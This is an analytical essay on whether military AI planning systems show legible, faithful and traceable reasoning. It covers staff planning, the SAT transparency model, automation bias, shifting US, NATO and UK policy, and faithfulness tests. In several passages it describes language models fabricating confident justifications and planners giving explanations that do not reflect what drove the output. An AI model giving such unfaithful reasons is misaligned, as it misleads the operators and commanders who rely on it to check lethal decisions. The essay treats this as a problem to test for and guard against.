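# Legible and Traceable Reasoning in AI Systems for Military Decisions

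## AI planning systems and what it means for their reasoning to be legible

An AI planning system is software that proposes a military plan, a target or a course of action for a person to accept, change or reject. That person, called the operator, may be a lieutenant moving trucks or a general with a staff of hundreds. Decision-support software goes back to the 1970s, but language models that can draft whole plans are recent. Armed forces now test or use AI for jobs ranging from resupply to artillery targeting.

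An operator can guard against a bad recommendation only if they can recognise it. They often have only minutes to do so, and they have rarely seen the data behind the recommendation. Legal commentators and engineers have therefore asked that AI planning systems show their reasoning, confidence and sources, and official AI principles contain similar demands. These demands are usually described as calls for "transparency" or "explainability". Each term covers several properties, and a system can have some of them without the others, so treating them as a single property causes much confusion.

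Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, distinguishes military AI systems that gather and display battlefield data, such as the TITAN ground system, from those that suggest courses of action, such as Thunderforge, a Pentagon project for drafting and war-gaming plans with language models. Both kinds can mislead operators, but a system that suggests courses of action also narrows the options before the operator sees them. Rosen and Anderson-Samways make this point in *AI Decision Support Systems* to challenge the assumption that requiring human approval preserves human judgement.

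### How a staff compares courses of action

U.S. Army staffs plan using the military decision-making process (MDMP), which the Army's *Staff Processes in LSCO Part III* (2026) describes as the primary planning process for division staffs. The Lightning Press' *Military Decision Making Process (MDMP)* lists its seven steps: receipt of the mission, mission analysis, development of courses of action, analysis of them by war-gaming, comparison, approval, and production of orders. A course of action is one possible way to carry out the mission. The staff works out what the order requires and what the terrain and the enemy allow, drafts a few courses of action, plays each one through against the enemy's likely responses, and compares them for the commander.

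To compare the options, staffs can use a decision matrix. The U.S. Army techniques manual *ATP 5-0.2-1* includes an example. In an invented case, a battalion needs fuel and ammunition, and two roads lead to it. The northern route takes 6 hours and crosses a bridge, while the southern route takes 9 hours and crosses none. The staff ranks the routes on speed (north 1, south 2) and on certainty of getting through (south 1, north 2), then picks the route with the lower total. With equal weights, the routes tie at 3. If speed counts double, north scores 4 and south 5, so the trucks go north. If certainty counts double, north scores 5 and south 4, so they go south.

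The roads are the same in those two results. Only the weights differ, and they are somebody's judgement about what matters. With a human staff, the commander can ask the officer who built the matrix why speed counted double.

Software is now involved in nearly every step of military planning. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) lists tasks that officials and vendors have proposed for it. The planning tasks include theatre resupply, pairing weapons with targets, and generating courses of action. Some proposals would also have software forecast a course of action's chance of success.

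Small Wars Journal's *Enhancing Mission Analysis* (2026) describes a trial of the mission-analysis step at the U.S. Army Command and General Staff College. Fourteen students took about 5 hours using conventional means. Two students using language-model agents took 2 hours, including an hour to set up the agents. One agent read the order, doctrine and commander's guidance and wrote the staff estimates; another covered intelligence; a third merged their work into a problem statement and a mission statement; and a fourth turned the results into a briefing. The paper rates that briefing 60% equivalent to the human one, or 90% excluding slides that depended on maps and diagrams, which the agents could not draw. These percentages are weak evidence because they come from a single comparison and the paper describes no outside graders.

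The briefing agent had no access to the original scenario documents, so everything on its slides came from the other agents' summaries. A commander who doubted a line would have had to work back through generated text to reach the order itself. Risk assessments were missing, which the paper attributes to gaps in the instructions given to the agents. The paper also takes seriously the concern that well-organised machine prose can hide trade-offs that a human staff would have argued about aloud.

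Newer tools do more of the planning. The Army Research Laboratory's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026) presents COA-GPT, an experimental platform that generates and compares options and lets leaders convey their intent by drawing on a shared map. The laboratory took it to a large Army exercise at Fort Irwin, California, in July 2026. It claims the platform could compress planning from "days or hours to seconds" but gives no measurement. If the claim is even roughly right, checking the plan becomes the slowest part of planning.

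### Search planners, trained models and language models

How to show a system's reasoning depends on the kind of system. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Saying "AI"* that criticisms of one type of military AI often don't apply to another, and explanation is a good example. Suppose software now handles the resupply problem, relying on a survey of the bridge, a weather forecast and an estimate of the threat on each road.

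A search planner could choose the route. It represents the road network as points joined by segments, attaches a cost to each segment (time, fuel, exposure to fire) and looks for the path with the lowest total, subject to rules such as a weight limit on the bridge. Say the bridge lies halfway. A convoy that finds it impassable after 3 hours must drive 3 hours back and then take the southern road for 9, which makes 15 hours in all. If *p* is the chance that the bridge is passable, the northern route takes on average

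6*p* + 15(1 − *p*) = 15 − 9*p* hours.

The northern route's average time is shorter than the southern route's 9 hours whenever *p* is above two thirds. At *p* = 0.9 the average is 6.9 hours, so the planner recommends north.

This sum is the actual reason for the recommendation, and anyone can check it by hand, but it may be the wrong sum to use. If the battalion runs out of fuel in 10 hours, the planner should minimise the chance of arriving late, not the average travel time. The northern route carries a 10% chance of arriving five hours too late, while the southern route carries none, leaving aside breakdowns and ambushes. An operator who can see what the planner minimises will notice this problem, but one who sees only the recommendation to go north will not.

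*Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (Park, Shim and Kim, 2026) describes rule-based military software as highly interpretable for this sort of reason. This is less true of large problems. Comparing two roads takes one sum, but a real network has thousands of segments. A person could in principle inspect a planner's comparison of them all, but it would be too long to read in practice.

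The threat estimate comes from a model that developers train on examples, perhaps drone images and records of past ambushes, rather than from written rules. The model then turns new images into a score for each road. Each score depends on a very large set of learned numbers, few of which correspond to anything an officer would recognise. Park and colleagues note that critics object to this opacity in models that learn the whole path from raw data to output. Such models also tend to fail without any obvious sign when conditions change. Probasco and colleagues give the example of a model that learned to find flooded buildings in overhead pictures of Houston, which would not necessarily do well on the landscapes of Germany or Russia. Similarly, a threat model trained on desert ambushes may still return a normal-looking score for a forest road, even if that score is unreliable.

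A language model, the third kind, generates text piece by piece from patterns in the text on which its developers trained it. It can draft the resupply order and add a paragraph of reasons like one a competent staff officer would write. But those reasons are also generated text, and even a careful reader can't tell from them whether they match whatever led to the plan. CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, warns that these models can state wrong information confidently and fabricate justifications. Probasco and colleagues also worry about products that vendors pitch as an all-purpose "battle buddy", because a conversational interface encourages operators to try tasks that nobody has tested.

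Fielded products combine different kinds of AI. Wood and colleagues describe Palantir's MetaConstellation, which combines image-recognition models, text-analysis models, alerts triggered by rules the user sets, and an interface for questions in plain English. In a resupply system built the same way, a search algorithm would choose a route based partly on a trained model's threat score, and a language model would explain the route to the operator. The explanation can go wrong wherever one component relies on another's output.

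### Legible, faithful, traceable

Reasoning is *legible* when its intended user can follow and check each step in the time available. In the U.S. Army's *Army teams with industry to refine AI potential supporting command and control*, leaders describe their overarching goal as "human decisions at machine speed", which leaves users few minutes to follow the steps.

An explanation is *faithful* when it reports what produced the output. Rosen and Anderson-Samways suggest that the Pentagon could require the systems it buys to give reasoning traces that are faithful and human-readable, and they are right to ask for the two separately. An output is *traceable* when investigators can reconstruct its data, model version and processing steps. *Provenance* is the narrower record of where one piece of information came from, when, and what anyone did to it on the way. *Confidence* is the system's own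 estimate of how likely its output is to be right. It is *calibrated* when it matches how often its outputs are right, so that outputs with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time.

An explanation can be clear and quick to read without accurately describing how the system reached its recommendation. For example, a technician might forget to connect the bridge survey to a resupply planner, which then picks the northern route only because it is shorter. If the screen reads "Northern route recommended, because the bridge is sound and the weather is clear," that explanation is false even if the bridge happens to be sound, because the planner did not use the bridge's condition or the weather to choose the route.

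A complete log of an AI planner's decision might run to 40,000 lines and include every segment the planner compared, every software version and every image used to produce the threat score. An accident board could reconstruct the whole decision from it in a month, but it is too long for an operator with ten minutes to use.

An explanation can be faithful and legible without being traceable. If each new weather forecast overwrites the last, the operator at eight in the morning may read an accurate account of why the system chose the northern route, but nobody can reproduce it by evening. A bridge survey can have impeccable provenance, with an engineer's name, a date and no alterations, and still be worthless if there has been a flood since. A system can also be well calibrated over hundreds of crossings while no one can say how it reached its answer on this one. An operator approaching a particular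 bridge can use that system's figure of 90%, but has no reasoning to check.

### The three levels of the SAT model

Researchers who study operators needed a way to specify what a display should contain. The scheme that much of the defence research adopted comes from Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, a U.S. Army Research Laboratory report, and goes by the initials SAT. It borrows from Mica Endsley's account of situation awareness, in which a person perceives the elements of a situation, comprehends what they mean together, and projects what will happen next. Chen and colleagues turned this into three levels of information about the machine:

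- Level 1 covers its current state, its goals and intentions, and the action it proposes.
- Level 2 covers its reasoning and the constraints it took into account.
- Level 3 covers the outcomes it projects, the likelihood of success or failure, and the uncertainty in those projections.

Unlike Endsley's stages, the SAT levels do not have to build on one another. Chen and colleagues suggest that an operator in a hurry may need only the proposed action and the projected outcome. Level 2 is valuable when the operator has information that the machine lacks. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018), a later restatement of the model, gives the example of a planner that works under three constraints. According to intelligence reports that the planner never received, one of the constraints no longer matters. An operator who can see the constraints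 can tell the planner to drop that one.

In this tradition, "transparency" means how much of the aid's goals, reasoning and projected outcomes the display shows. Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, point out that some engineers use the word to mean the opposite, automation so smooth that the user looks through it without noticing it. They also cite an earlier review which found that experimenters disagreed about which information belongs to which SAT level.

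For the resupply problem, a bare recommendation would read "Northern route, 90%". A legible version might contain the following.

| Part of the display | Content | SAT level |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Deliver fuel and ammunition in the shortest average time | 1 |
| Proposal | Northern route, 6 hours, over the bridge. Alternative: southern route, 9 hours, no bridge | 1 |
| Reasons | North is 3 hours shorter; the bridge can bear the trucks; the threat is similar on both roads | 2 |
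| Sources | Bridge survey by army engineers, nine days old. Weather forecast from this morning, with heavy rain upstream. Threat estimate by a trained model, from last night's drone images | 2 |
| Projected outcome | 90% chance that the bridge is passable. 6 hours if it is, 15 if it is not | 3 |
| Turning point | Below a two-in-three chance that the bridge is passable, the southern route is faster on average | 3 |

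Chen and colleagues' definitions of the levels do not mention sources, so placing sources beside the reasons is a choice. They may be the most useful row. They tell the operator that the survey is nine days old and that heavy rain is due upstream, which together are grounds to telephone the engineers. The bare version includes neither fact. If the engineers say the bridge is now as likely to be usable as not, the operator can recalculate with *p* = 0.5. The northern route then averages 10.5 hours, so the trucks should go south.

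More information takes longer to read, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, so a display that fills all three levels can take longer to read than the definition of legible allows. The SAT model also specifies what kinds of information to show but includes no test of whether the information is true, so the planner with the disconnected survey could fill in every row of the table.

### Four outcomes, and two ways of leaning

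A display's usefulness depends on how operators respond to right and wrong recommendations. Chen and colleagues classify these responses using signal detection theory, a statistical framework for yes-or-no judgements under uncertainty.

| | Operator accepts | Operator rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation is right | Hit | Miss (disuse) |
| Recommendation is wrong | False alarm (misuse) | Correct rejection |

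*Misuse* is accepting a wrong recommendation and *disuse* is rejecting a correct one. The *hit rate* is the share of correct recommendations that the operator accepts. The *correct rejection rate* is the share of wrong recommendations that the operator rejects, so it measures how well operators catch errors. Chen and colleagues add a fifth case, in which the operator rightly overrides a wrong recommendation but substitutes another bad plan, for example by rejecting a route over a damaged bridge and sending the trucks through a minefield. They count this as an error, so their correct rejections also require a good replacement plan.

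The hit rate and the correct rejection rate need to be reported separately because a single accuracy figure hides whether an operator can tell good recommendations from bad ones. Suppose the system recommends the northern route 100 times and is right 90 times. An operator who accepts every recommendation makes 90 right decisions, with a hit rate of 100% and a correct rejection rate of zero. Another operator, who accepts 81 of the 90 good recommendations and rejects 8 of the 10 bad ones, makes 89 right decisions, with a hit rate of 90% and a correct rejection rate of 80%.

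In the example, a needless detour south adds 3 hours and a trip to a closed bridge adds 6. The operator who accepts everything loses 60 hours, while the more selective one loses 39 despite a lower score.

All of this assumes that someone can tell which recommendations were wrong. An experimenter can, having written the scenario, but this is harder in the field. If the bridge really had a 90% chance of holding and failed anyway, the recommendation was arguably sound and the convoy was unlucky. Drinkall makes the related point that strategic decisions seldom have a single right answer to score against.

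*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely on an automated aid more than its accuracy warrants. It can involve omission, where the operator misses a problem because no alert came, or commission, where they follow the aid despite signs that it is wrong. The 2018 restatement of SAT lists a highly reliable system, an inexperienced operator and a heavy workload as conditions that encourage it. *Algorithm aversion* is the tendency to distrust an aid more than its accuracy warrants. For example, an operator might meet one closed bridge and then refuse every northern route from a system that is right nine times in ten. Both terms describe a pattern over many decisions, judged against the aid's accuracy, so one wrong acceptance does not establish automation bias.

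Chen and colleagues therefore do not expect transparency to raise trust. A good display should lower trust in an unreliable system. A rise in correct rejections would not be enough to show that a display works, because an operator who became more suspicious of every recommendation would reject more of the good ones as well as the bad.

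## What defence rules require, and whether they should require explanations

A defence ministry could require its suppliers to build displays like the one for the northern route, with the goal, reasons, sources and projected outcome on one screen. The provisions in the main American, NATO and British texts are similar in aim, but worded so loosely that a supplier would struggle to know whether it had complied.

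### The wording of the rules

The U.S. Defense Department adopted five AI principles in 2020, one of which is that its AI should be "traceable". This goes beyond letting investigators reconstruct an output. Relevant personnel should have an appropriate understanding of the technology and how developers built it, and auditors should be able to examine its methods, data sources and documentation. These requirements concern the staff and documentation around a system, so a resupply-planning system could meet them with good manuals and trained staff even if its screen showed only "Northern route, 90%".

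Directive 3000.09, the department's policy on autonomy in weapons, gave the principles force. Deputy Secretary Ashton Carter issued it in 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, and the department reissued it in 2023. An official summary by the Department of War, as the Defense Department now also calls itself, lists the main requirements. A weapon's design must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, the weapon must have performed well under realistic conditions, and any AI in it must be consistent with the 2020 principles. The directive also calls for controls that trained operators can readily understand. Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, cites it among the official texts that treat explainability as a factor in responsible use. But the directive governs weapon systems, and much planning software is not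 part of one, such as a program that chooses a road for supply trucks.

Even for weapons, the directive's central phrase is open to interpretation. Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that neither version makes clear what an "appropriate level" of judgement is or who determines it. The 2023 text also replaced "shall", which signals a legal obligation, with "will". A Pentagon official told campaigners that the change only followed the department's style guide. Michael Horowitz, who presented the new version to reporters, acknowledged that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system," Breaking Defense reported.

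NATO's first AI strategy went further. It made "Explainability and Traceability" a core principle and required military AI to be "appropriately understandable and transparent". Scott Sullivan, a law professor at West Point, describes the retreat since then in the Lieber Institute's *Targeting in the Black Box* (2024). NATO's revised strategy recommitted the alliance to its principles but set no goals for explainability. The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States and other countries adopted in 2023, omits explainability, though its signatories commit to transparent and auditable methods, data, design procedures and documentation. Sullivan objects that this covers what goes into a model but not the model itself. The declaration is not legally binding, and NATO's principles are political commitments that each ally implements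 itself.

In 2024, Britain's Ministry of Defence published JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, which instructs the ministry's own organisations on putting a set of ethical principles from 2022 into practice. The "understanding" principle requires the relevant people to appropriately understand an AI system and its outputs, and requires designers to build in the means for them to do so. Because it covers outputs, the British rule comes closer than the American principle to what the person using the system needs.

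The American, NATO and British texts all rely on "appropriate" or "appropriately". A flexible standard makes sense because a gun that shoots down missiles and a program that drafts campaigns require different kinds of understanding. But someone has to decide what the standard means for each system, and the texts don't specify how much understanding is enough for any particular use.

### What the Pentagon changed in 2026

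On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, issued a new AI strategy for the Department of War (2026). It does not mention the 2020 principles or Directive 3000.09, so it does not explicitly repeal them. But Hegseth ordered the department's chief digital and AI office to bring all existing AI guidance into line with the strategy. He also set up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive any requirement not set by statute, including those in the principles and the directive. Hegseth states in the memorandum that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The word "interpretable" appears once, in the description of a deterrence project.

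Hegseth also redefined responsible AI. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* quotes him as saying the term now means "objectively truthful AI capabilities" that the department employs securely and within the law. A planner could satisfy that definition without showing any reasons.

The strategy memorandum sets out to remove "blockers" in data sharing, permission to run software on military networks, test and evaluation, certification, contracting and hiring. A separate passage on responsible AI targets diversity policies and the limits that vendors place on military use. Defense One (2026) therefore went a little beyond the text when it read the strategy as counting responsible AI and ethics among the blockers. Test and evaluation is the worrying item for anyone who wants explanations, because testing is how the department would find out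 whether an explanation was true.

In April the Pentagon revised its joint targeting doctrine, which sets out how American forces decide what to fire at. The document is not public, but Bloomberg News reviewed it and reported that a new chapter envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The doctrine warns against over-reliance on AI output without human oversight. It also calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" on decisions made with AI, but does not supply them. Commanders remain responsible for following the law of war whatever tool they use. Nothing Bloomberg quotes would require that the tool give reasons.

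The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) followed in June and outranks both. It requires AI across the national security agencies to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and defines each word. Explainability and traceability are not among these requirements. The closest is controllability, defined as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and to take corrective action. A commander who monitors outcomes will learn that the trucks failed to arrive, but this does not help an operator judge the route before they leave. The memorandum also rescinds the Biden administration's 2024 memorandum on AI in national security and its associated guidance, and gives nobody outside the government a right to sue over any breach.

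President Trump's memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09, a deadline that had passed by the end of September. The 2023 version was still in effect in May, according to Lyngaas in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*. The update was still pending in late July, when Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* for revising the directive's definitions. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a replacement by early October. The 2020 principles and the 2023 directive therefore still apply on paper, although officials have orders to rewrite the guidance and a board can waive it. Congress evidently expects waivers, since its *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, concerns notification of them under the directive. None of this changes the NATO or British texts.

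### Whether a system could fail

None of these public texts sets a minimum standard for explanations. The planner with the disconnected bridge survey displays a false reason for its choice, but an inspector applying the 2020 principles would find data sources, documentation and trained staff. NATO's principle requires the system to be understandable, and the planner's stated reason, "the bridge is sound", is easy to understand. A weapon can fail the directive's requirement to perform under realistic conditions. If that requirement applied to the planner, it might pass as long as the bridges in the test happened to be sound.

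The Pentagon has shown that it can write a checkable rule for AI use. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes an instruction, in force since 8 September 2026, for teams that use AI to write software. Teams must record the models, versions and significant datasets involved, treat AI-written code as unverified input, and have a person approve any AI-generated change to safety-critical functions. An auditor can ask for the record to check that the team kept it. The instruction covers software development, not military plans, so the code inside a planning tool may need a better record than the plans it produces.

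A comparable rule for explanations would need to specify a user, a time limit and a fault to find. For example, trained operators might get ten minutes to review each of 20 recommendations, five of which contain planted faults such as an outdated survey. The system would pass if the operators rejected at least four of the five faulty recommendations and accepted at least 12 of the 15 sound ones. These thresholds are invented, and setting real ones would require evidence about what operators can manage. But a system could fail this test, and operators could not make it pass by rejecting every recommendation.

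### The argument from the law of armed conflict

The legal case for explanations starts from duties that commanders have whatever software they use. They must distinguish military targets from civilians. They must not attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive in relation to the expected military advantage. And they must take feasible precautions, including verifying the target. Sullivan's Lieber Institute essay argues that a commander cannot properly do any of this without knowing the basis for a recommendation.

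Distinction is easier to apply to a tank than to a civilian who may be taking part in the fighting. According to an American naval handbook that Sullivan cites, international law has no definition of this category, and combatants must make an "honest determination" from the relevant facts available. Suppose a targeting aid puts a score of 0.9 beside a man's photograph. The score means something different if it rests on images of him carrying a rocket launcher than if it rests on whom he telephones. A commander who sees only the number can't tell what evidence it rests on, and so can't weigh it against other facts.

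Proportionality raises a different difficulty. Sullivan accepts that software may estimate civilian harm very well, but military advantage depends on the wider campaign and changes with it. Imagine a program that scores each possible strike as

*V* − *wD*,

where *V* is its military value in points, *D* is the expected number of civilian deaths and *w* is the number of points each death costs. A strike with a value of 10 and three expected deaths scores 4 if *w* is 2, so the program recommends it. If *w* is 4 the score is −2, and the program advises against. As with the two roads, only the weight has changed. Whoever chose *w* did the weighing that the law assigns to the commander, perhaps months earlier and in another country. Germany's official view, which Sullivan quotes, is that "no abstract calculations" of military advantage are possible, which would seem to rule out any fixed *w*.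 At the least, the commander needs to see the estimate of deaths separately from any judgement about whether they are acceptable.

Sullivan bases the duty to take precautions on Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which requires "constant care" to spare civilians. He reasons that a commander can hardly verify a target without knowing what information made it a target. The United States has not ratified the protocol, though it accepts a duty to take feasible precautions.

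This last step supports a narrower requirement than a general right to explanations. Verifying a target requires evidence about the target, which a commander can get by sending a drone for another look, without understanding the model. To know what to check, the commander needs the software's sources and their dates. A faithful account of the model's internal calculation matters more when no second look is possible, because the operator then has little else to rely on.

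The word "feasible" can also be read in two ways. Lyngaas reports that Michael Kurilla, a retired general, described the targeting system he helped build at U.S. Central Command as able to handle more than a thousand targets every 24 hours. One reviewer taking a thousand targets in turn would have 86 seconds for each. A lawyer could argue that reading a page of reasons is not feasible at that rate, or that a force should not attack at a rate that leaves no time to verify. The second reading seems closer to the purpose of the rule, because under the first a commander could escape the duty by speeding up.

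### Blame and the operator who could have known

In a statement to NOTUS for *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, the Pentagon said that responsibility for the lawful use of AI lies with the operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself". This is fair to operators only if they have some way to tell when the software is wrong. Gary Corn, a former deputy legal counsel to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Lyngaas that an investigation into a mistaken strike, such as February's attack on a school in Iran, would examine whether it was reasonable to rely on the intelligence and on any AI system behind it.

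An operator who saw only "90%" can say that nothing on the screen gave grounds for doubt. Their superiors may answer that the operator had the final say, and the people who bought the system may blame both. A fuller display makes it easier to decide who is responsible, because an operator who saw the age of the bridge survey and the rain forecast, and sent the trucks anyway, cannot claim to have been unaware of them.

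Operators have reason to be wary of this, because a supplier could fill the screen with caveats that nobody has time to read and so shift the blame to the person with ten minutes to decide. A fair rule would count only information that was legible to the operator.

Blame can also extend beyond the operator. An official who fields an untested planner can be at fault for every bad route it produces, even if they never saw any of them. Showing this fault requires test records and logs, so this part of the argument supports traceability after the event more than explanations before it.

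### Training and teamwork in place of explanation

Nathan Wood, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks explainability matters less to soldiers than official texts suggest. Many autonomous weapons contain little or no AI. Anti-radiation missiles home in on signals from radar stations and jammers, and guns that defend against missiles identify threats mainly by speed and heading. Users need to predict what these weapons will do, which they can learn through training. Wood compares more sophisticated systems to animals in combat roles, whose handlers learn to anticipate them without a full explanation of their behaviour. When the AI is truly opaque, he expects explanations to help engineers trace faults, but he thinks close human–machine teams matter more for the people who deploy it. He also fears that an explanation could make a system seem safer than it is and so encourage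 carelessness.

This argument is persuasive for missiles, but operators can't learn a planning system as easily in the same way, because every order poses a new problem. An operator who has learned in training that the planner tends to misjudge bridges after floods still won't know from that training that today's recommendation relies on a survey made before the rain.

Wood also sets a demanding standard for teams in which a person approves each engagement. That person, he writes, must understand the system and the situation well enough to judge the system's reliability and halt it if necessary. For a plan, that means knowing what it assumes and which information went into it. He also assumes, on the basis of good faith, that designers will set targeting systems conservatively, so that they miss some real targets to avoid hitting the wrong ones. An operator who cannot see that setting has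 to trust that it is conservative.

His worry about carelessness is a factual claim about operators that experiments can test. It may well hold for some kinds of explanation and not others. A fluent paragraph supporting the northern route is reassuring whether or not it is true, while the words "nine days old" beside the bridge survey are more likely to make someone call to check the bridge's condition.

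### Plans too clever to follow

In *Alien Oracles* (2025), Andrew Hill, who teaches at the U.S. Army War College, and Dustin Blair, an Army officer, argue that the best machine-made plans may be beyond human understanding. They cite Move 37, which the program AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol and which experts at first took for a mistake. They argue that the more original a plan is, the harder it will be for a commander to understand, and that insisting on an explanation may only produce a comforting fiction, like the story of Santa Claus that accounts for a child's presents. A commander who refuses every plan they can't understand may also lose to an enemy who accepts such plans.

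They propose cross-checking instead, modelled on artillery units, which calculate firing data independently and fire only when the answers match. Several separately developed AIs would work on the same problem. The plan would go to the commander if their answers agreed, and otherwise a person would find out why they differed.

Agreement is good evidence only if the AIs make their mistakes independently. Suppose three AI planners each choose the wrong road 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, all three are wrong together in one case in a thousand (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). Now suppose they all use the same bridge survey, and in 8% of cases it is out of date and all three choose the wrong road as a result. Each planner can still be wrong 10% of the time overall, but all three are now wrong together about 8% of the time, which is eighty times as often. Hill and Blair suggest using different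 algorithms or training data, but that would not help here because the fault is in the shared input. An operator who could see the survey's date might notice that it was out of date.

The proposal also works poorly for the very plans that motivate it. If only one AI is good enough to find the equivalent of Move 37, the others will recommend something more ordinary. The cross-check would let conventional plans through, but this disagreement would send the brilliant one to a human who, by assumption, cannot understand it.

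Hill and Blair's opening example suggests that people can often follow what a plan assumes, and where it would fail, much more easily than they can invent the plan or retrace the search that found it. In 1863 Ulysses Grant proposed to take Vicksburg by leaving his supply lines and marching his army between two enemy forces. William Sherman expected disaster but followed orders, and the city fell. Sherman was wrong about the outcome, but he understood the plan well enough to name the assumption he doubted. Similarly, a planner may compare thousands of road segments before proposing an odd detour, but the operator can still check whether the detour has a bridge on it.

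Some plans might be impossible to explain even in that way. The evidence for this so far comes from games such as Go, where the rules are fixed and every match ends with a clear result, so a program can practise against itself millions of times. It is an open question whether strategy in war contains many effective moves that people can't explain. If it does, a strict rule on explanations would mean giving up some effective plans, and Hill and Blair are right that someone would have to decide whether to accept that loss.

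### Tested reliability, and the fit of the whole arrangement

A commander who can't follow an AI planner's reasoning might still trust its record, just as patients take medicines they can't explain because the drugs did well in trials. White House policy leans this way, since it emphasises reliability and orders standard methods of testing. The approach makes sense for a model that identifies vehicles in images, because people can check its answers, count the errors and publish an error rate that should hold in similar conditions.

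The number of trials needed makes testing difficult. To be 95% confident that a system fails less than 1% of the time, testers need about 300 trials without a failure, since 0.99 to the power of 300 is just under 0.05. The system also must not change during testing. The Department of War strategy directs officials to arrange for the latest models to reach the forces within 30 days of public release. Testers who had all 30 days would have to run ten trials a day, each with a known right answer, and then start again with the next model.

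Plans are also hard to score, even afterwards, and C. Anthony Pfaff of the Army War College builds his alternative on this point. In *From Reliability to Fit*, Pfaff (2026) observes that a successful plan may have rested on a spurious correlation. He adds a warning from John Zerilli and colleagues that an AI can be most dangerous when it is most reliable, because people stop watching a system that seldom fails. A good record also describes many cases, not the particular plan an officer has to judge. An officer who hears that the engineers have closed the bridge needs to know whether the planner had that report, and can't learn this from the planner's success rate over the past year.

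Pfaff proposes that armies judge how well people, models, data and procedures together fit the environment in which they operate. He would assess three kinds of fit in every decision cycle. Representational fit is whether the system finds the relevant information and presents it accurately and intelligibly, with a tolerable amount of effort. Inferential fit is whether people and machines together produce plausible explanations that suit the context and can guide action. Adaptive fit is whether those explanations lead to timely decisions and whether feedback improves the next cycle.

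*Fighting with Data* (Pfaff, 2026) describes a hypothetical case in which a model flags a group of armoured vehicles in a valley because they are too spread out for defence and too irregularly spaced for an attack. Soldiers suspect a feint, or perhaps an air-defence battery hidden nearby. They have the model look for radio signals and supply movements that would support either guess, and it revises its assessment as evidence arrives.

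This is a good argument against choosing AI on test scores alone, but explanations are still needed. The soldiers could form their hypotheses because they knew what was odd about the vehicles. An alert reading "anomaly, 90%" would have given them no basis for a hypothesis. Pfaff's criteria include intelligible presentation and plausible explanation, so a rule that required good fit would already require some legibility.

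Advocates of explanation should still take his warning about trust seriously. When nobody can check an output against reality, users come to trust it according to how well it matches their experience, which can reinforce their biases. An explanation can also reinforce those biases, because reasons that echo what the operator already believed will sound convincing.

Fit is a poor standard for single decisions, though, because it becomes apparent over repeated cycles. Pfaff compares the resulting trust to that of a predator, which need not catch all its prey, only enough to survive. A commander might reasonably judge a season of supply runs that way, but the law of armed conflict applies to each attack separately, so a good average does not excuse an unlawful attack.

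### Human subordinates are opaque too

Commanders already act on advice from people whose minds they cannot inspect. A staff officer may favour a route on a hunch and think of the reasons afterwards. Hill and Blair note that Sherman went along with Grant because he knew and trusted him. It can therefore seem odd to demand more insight into an AI system's reasoning than into an officer's.

Armies require staff officers, such as captains, to present their comparison of the options, defend the weights they used and say where their information came from. American intelligence analysts work under written standards for expressing confidence and describing sources. A commander can question these people, knows something about their training and earlier work, and can dismiss them. Different people also make different mistakes, whereas a flawed model can repeat the same mistake in every headquarters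 that uses it.

The comparison supports requiring a planning system to provide what a commander could ask of a captain: the assumptions, the weight given to each factor, the sources with their dates, and answers to follow-up questions. It does not support requiring a complete account of the model's inner workings, since no captain could provide the equivalent. The comparison also depends on the answers being honest. A captain who claims that the survey supports the northern route without having read it is lying and risks their career, whereas a language model can produce the same sentence at no risk to itself.

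## Tests of whether a system's stated reasons are its real reasons

A tester can check a system's stated reason by changing the fact it cites and running the system again. If a planner recommends the northern route "because the bridge is sound", the tester changes the survey to show the bridge down and reruns the planner. If it still recommends north, it was not relying on the bridge's condition. Most tests of faithfulness are versions of this experiment. What a tester can change, and how much the result proves, depends on whether the system is a search planner, a trained model or a language model.

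### Asking a planner for the plan it didn't choose

People who are shown a plan seldom ask how the planning algorithm works. Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, showed 15 people plans in three settings and collected 168 questions. Eleven were "how" or "what" questions. In about 90%, people were in effect asking why the plan did one thing rather than another, and the most common type of question was why a particular action was in the plan at all.

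A contrastive explanation answers such a question by making the planner work out the alternative. Suppose the resupply planner simply assumes that the bridge is sound, so that the northern route takes 6 hours. The method of Krarup and colleagues then has four steps:

1. The operator asks, "Why does the convoy cross the bridge rather than avoid it?"
2. The software turns the question into a constraint, in this case that no plan may cross the bridge.
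3. It adds the constraint to the original planning problem and leaves everything else alone.
4. The same planner solves the new problem, and the operator compares the two plans.

The planner now returns the southern route, at 9 hours. *Towards Explainable AI Planning as a Service* (2019), an earlier paper on the same approach, says the comparison should list the actions that stay, those that drop out, those that come in, and the difference in cost. Here loading and unloading stay, the southern road replaces the northern road and the bridge, and the plan takes 3 hours longer. The operator can follow up with another constraint, such as arrival before dark, and may end up preferring a plan of their own.

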